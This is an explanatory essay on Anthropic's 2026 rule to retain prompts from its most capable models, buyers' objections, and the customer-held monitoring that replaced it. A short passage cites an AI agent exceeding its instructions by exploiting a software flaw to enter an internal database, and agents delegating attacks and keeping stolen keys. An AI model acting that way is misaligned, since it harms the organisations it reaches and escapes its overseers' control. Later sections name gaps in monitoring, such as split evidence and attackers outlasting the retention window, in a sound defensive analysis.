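Theft of an access key can be harder to spot, because each of the thief's requests may look ordinary. Often the only sign is a change in how the account is used. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of that document, Anthropic had seen attackers use stolen accounts and keys against the customers who owned them. It had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. The Storm-2139 network had also used stolen keys, on Azure.

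AI agents add to the problem because they can work for long periods and pass tasks to one another. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys between sessions. An agent can also exceed its instructions even when no criminal is involved, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

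A provider can notice some of this without storing full conversations. Even under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers, so it could presumably notice an account that repeatedly set them off. But a classifier would probably rate both of Houze's questions as harmless, and software needs the text of both to connect them.

### Why banks, hospitals and law firms want nothing kept

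A law firm may give a model privileged letters from a client, and a bank may give it the terms of an unannounced takeover. Rules limit who can see such material. Their own staff have the training and clearance to handle it, but an AI company's reviewers usually don't.

Storing data with the developer also creates paperwork for buyers. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic wrote that buyers had told it they must notify their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits for each additional vendor that holds their data. Buyers that review their suppliers every year must also add that vendor to the review.

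Stored data can be stolen or demanded by a court. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it never had their data. A promise not to train on customers' data, which Anthropic also makes to businesses, would not have protected that data from the order.

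### Anthropic's rule of 9 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave approved partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required Anthropic or its cloud partner to keep every prompt and output from both models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. The requirement would also apply to later models of similar ability, which Anthropic calls "covered models". *Covered Models* listed six by late November.

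The rule affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought from Anthropic directly or through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, Azure's service for hosted models. On Foundry, a customer with ZDR had to open a separate Azure subscription to use Fable 5. Nothing changed for consumers or for most businesses that bought directly from Anthropic, because the company already stored their conversations.

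Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode agreements customers had already negotiated, and that customers could not opt out. They could keep zero data retention (ZDR) only by staying with an older Claude model. Forrester also warned that a company's software suppliers might switch to Fable 5 overnight, which could send the company's data to the model even if the company had refused to use it.

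Anthropic said its employees could read a conversation only if its systems had flagged potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use tools that prevented copying, and a log they could not alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

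No US or EU law appears to have required Anthropic's rule. Forrester noted that the White House's voluntary window for examining new models was also 30 days, and wrote that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now "adjacent concepts". The two periods seem to have little else in common, since Anthropic's rule concerns customers' conversations after a model's release.

### Microsoft sells the model but holds it back from staff

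The day after the release, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that Fable 5 was missing from the model menu in the versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that Microsoft employees used. Other Claude models were still on the menu because they ran under ZDR. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, relaying a Reuters summary, said Microsoft's legal teams were still evaluating the new requirements. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* said the company worried about staff sharing confidential information with the model.

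Microsoft was already selling Fable 5 to its own customers through Foundry and GitHub Copilot, and promoting its "strong safeguards". It was therefore passing Anthropic's terms on to customers before its own lawyers had accepted them for Microsoft's use. This suggests that Microsoft had not judged the terms acceptable before offering them to others, though that isn't necessarily hypocritical, since each customer can decide about its own data.

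Other organisations also avoided Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on problems it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept the questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses also declined to use the model, but gives no number.

Not every buyer objected in public. When Anthropic first posted the rule, it included praise from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. In September, Stripe also praised the system that let customers hold the data themselves. Endorsements that a seller collects are weak evidence of which arrangement buyers prefer.

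In its risk report of 14 August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Five days later, OpenAI announced that it would not adopt such a rule.

### What Amazon Bedrock keeps

Bedrock customers had been used to AWS storing almost nothing. By October AWS had separate retention rules for different developers' models.

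| Models on Bedrock, October 2026 | What AWS keeps to look for abuse | Human review | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS may review what a classifier flags | Customers eligible for Anthropic's new programme, until 31 December |
| OpenAI's models, except four open-weight ones | Only what a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | None mentioned; automated checks | Eligible customers who ask their AWS account team |
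| Most other models | Normally nothing, apart from apparent child abuse images | AWS may review those images | No exemption from the image checks |

On the same service, AWS kept all data for one developer's models but only flagged traffic for another's. This is good evidence that cloud platforms follow developers' decisions, because AWS would have had little reason to treat the two differently if it had judged for itself how much data it needed to catch attackers.

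Customers also needed to know whether Anthropic would receive the stored data. In June Anthropic told Bedrock customers that the data "stays in your AWS environment", which a customer could easily take to mean its own AWS account. But Anthropic also described its own approved reviewers without exempting Bedrock, which could suggest that they would read flagged Bedrock conversations.

AWS's October documentation is clearer on this. It says that AWS stores and processes the data itself, does any human review and does not share the data with the developer. By then, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* had shortened the assurance to "stays in AWS". The statements are consistent if "your AWS environment" meant Amazon's systems and not the customer's own storage. They don't show that AWS handled everything this way in June.

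The product names probably added to the confusion. Amazon customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data as it does for direct customers. A law firm that wanted to keep its letters from Anthropic's reviewers would have needed to use Bedrock instead.

Bedrock still posed problems for some buyers. If a customer lets AWS route requests between regions, AWS stores the data in the region that processes the request, which may be a problem for a bank that has to keep records in one country. Under the ordinary 30-day rule, AWS staff might also still read a flagged conversation.

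### OpenAI keeps zero retention

On 19 August, OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering ZDR to eligible business customers for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

The conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. Software examines related conversations together. If it finds a problem, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees with the decision can choose to show OpenAI the conversation.

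The one exception to zero retention is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for people to review.

OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers, and promised to start rolling it out and publish a technical paper in September. The announcement therefore gave buyers an alternative to Anthropic's terms without showing that OpenAI's method caught as much misuse as Anthropic's.

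On 20 August, a day after OpenAI's post, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the 30 days of data in their own clouds. Its source said the plan had been in development for months, with more than 100 customers involved. If so, OpenAI did not prompt the design, though it may have hurried the announcement.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, together with Claude Fable 5.1. With all its options turned on, it works like this:

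1. An employee or agent at the customer sends a request. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it as before, and the model answers.
2. The prompt and answer go into the customer's own cloud storage, such as Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage or Google Cloud Storage. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit log. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy after the transfer.
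3. Automated software reads a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. This contains no prompts or responses, so the customer can pass it to its ordinary security systems without spreading confidential text.
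5. The customer's security staff look up the conversations in their own storage and decide what to do. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read them.

On Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data, and pays the people who investigate the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned security teams at regulated firms that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue.

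The software still has to unlock the data to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* made this point about both companies' systems and criticized them for neither explaining how their software would unlock the data nor publishing an independent audit. Customers have to trust that the software sends out only what the developer says it does. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the AI researcher associated with its publisher, sits on Amazon's board, but its criticism is sound regardless.

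*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presented EFS as a retreat after pressure from enterprises. The headline overstates the change. The Stack reported that customers still had to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor, but could now choose where to store it.

### The autumn without retention

EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until EFS was ready. It later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. The offer covered customers' internal business applications, and some makers of products built on Claude could pass it on to their own eligible customers. Anthropic kept the right to withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse.

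Customers who weren't eligible remained under the 30-day rule, which Anthropic now described more loosely. In June it said it kept conversations longer than 30 days only if they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it. By October, it said a flag from the automated system was enough. The stated threshold for human review had also changed, from "potential serious harm" to "potential harm". The practice itself may not have changed, since Anthropic's list of covered models still mentioned safety investigations in November. A small company could not easily tell which description applied to it.

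*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The option was in public beta for eligible organisations. Pogorelec reported that EFS worked on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come.

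### How the buyers changed the rule

In June, Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered the model on Anthropic's terms and applied its rule to their cloud customers. None of the three appears to have publicly demanded different terms. The objections that changed the rule came from companies further down the supply chain.

Banks were the most influential buyers. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks, worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and keys and when a person could review the data. Anthropic also consulted companies such as Comcast, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the result "gives us exactly what we asked for". Anthropic chose which comments to publish, but the design supports Sharma's claim because it addresses the buyers'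 main complaints about storage, keys and human review.

Many large customers raised similar objections with Anthropic, and a rival was promising to address them. These buyers had much more influence over Anthropic's safeguard than a buyer has when it asks a supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and they used it mainly to protect their own information. The people an attacker might harm with Claude had no comparable role in the talks, although some of the buyers, especially banks, are likely targets themselves.

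### Whether the monitoring became weaker

The exemptions granted that autumn are the best evidence that buyers weakened the retention requirement. In August Anthropic had called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Within three weeks it was letting some of its largest customers use the same models without storing the text needed to detect such attacks. AWS's version of the exemption runs until 31 December. Real-time classifiers still checked each request, but Anthropic had introduced retention because it thought those checks were not enough.

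EFS restores the stored text but changes who acts on an alert. That could be a problem if the customer is the wrongdoer. For example, an alert about the Israeli military's mass surveillance on Azure would have achieved nothing if it had gone only to the unit responsible. A bank's security team might also be too busy to look at an alert. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it would learn of alerts, or what it would do if a customer ignored one. OpenAI's design is stronger here because OpenAI at least receives the type and severity of an alert and can suspend the account.

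Separate storage could also hide an attack that involves several companies. A thief with keys from five firms would leave part of the evidence in each firm's storage. Anthropic had argued that monitoring must connect activity across accounts, but did not say in the announcement whether its software could combine evidence from different customers.

The opposing argument is that buyers got more privacy and gave up little detection. Software still examines the full text over a period of time. When someone steals a key, the customer can often judge the alert best, because it can ask the employee whether they made the requests. Its staff can also read privileged documents that an outside reviewer should not see.

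The June rule also couldn't detect misuse by customers who refused to use the model. Those customers could stay with an older Claude model under ZDR or switch to OpenAI. If EFS brings them back, it may lead to more monitoring across requests than a stricter rule that they avoid.

The buyers probably improved the arrangement for cases involving stolen keys or agents that exceed their instructions, provided that someone reads the alerts. The evidence that they weakened safeguards is more convincing for the months of interim zero data retention and for customers who misuse the model themselves.

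A controlled test would help settle the dispute. An independent team could run the same simulated attacks against accounts under the June rule and under EFS, then compare how many attacks each system found and how long it took someone to stop them. Some attacks should be spread over several weeks. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the length of its rolling window, so outsiders can't tell whether a patient attacker could outlast it.

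Anthropic's records from June to August could show how much the original rule achieved. The useful figures are how many attacks the company found in the traffic of customers who previously had ZDR, and how many of those it would have missed without its own human reviewer. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. The report therefore contains no example of Anthropic using the 30-day rule to catch a cyberattack carried out with the models the rule covered.

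The rule may still have been useful. Fable 5 was available for less than three of those nine months, the report covers only selected cases, and the model's other safeguards may have deterred attackers. Figures on how customers respond to Safety Cases would be more informative, especially how many they investigate and how quickly they revoke a stolen key. A rise in misuse through exempt accounts between September and December would suggest that the stored data had been useful, though the rise would be hard to detect without that data.
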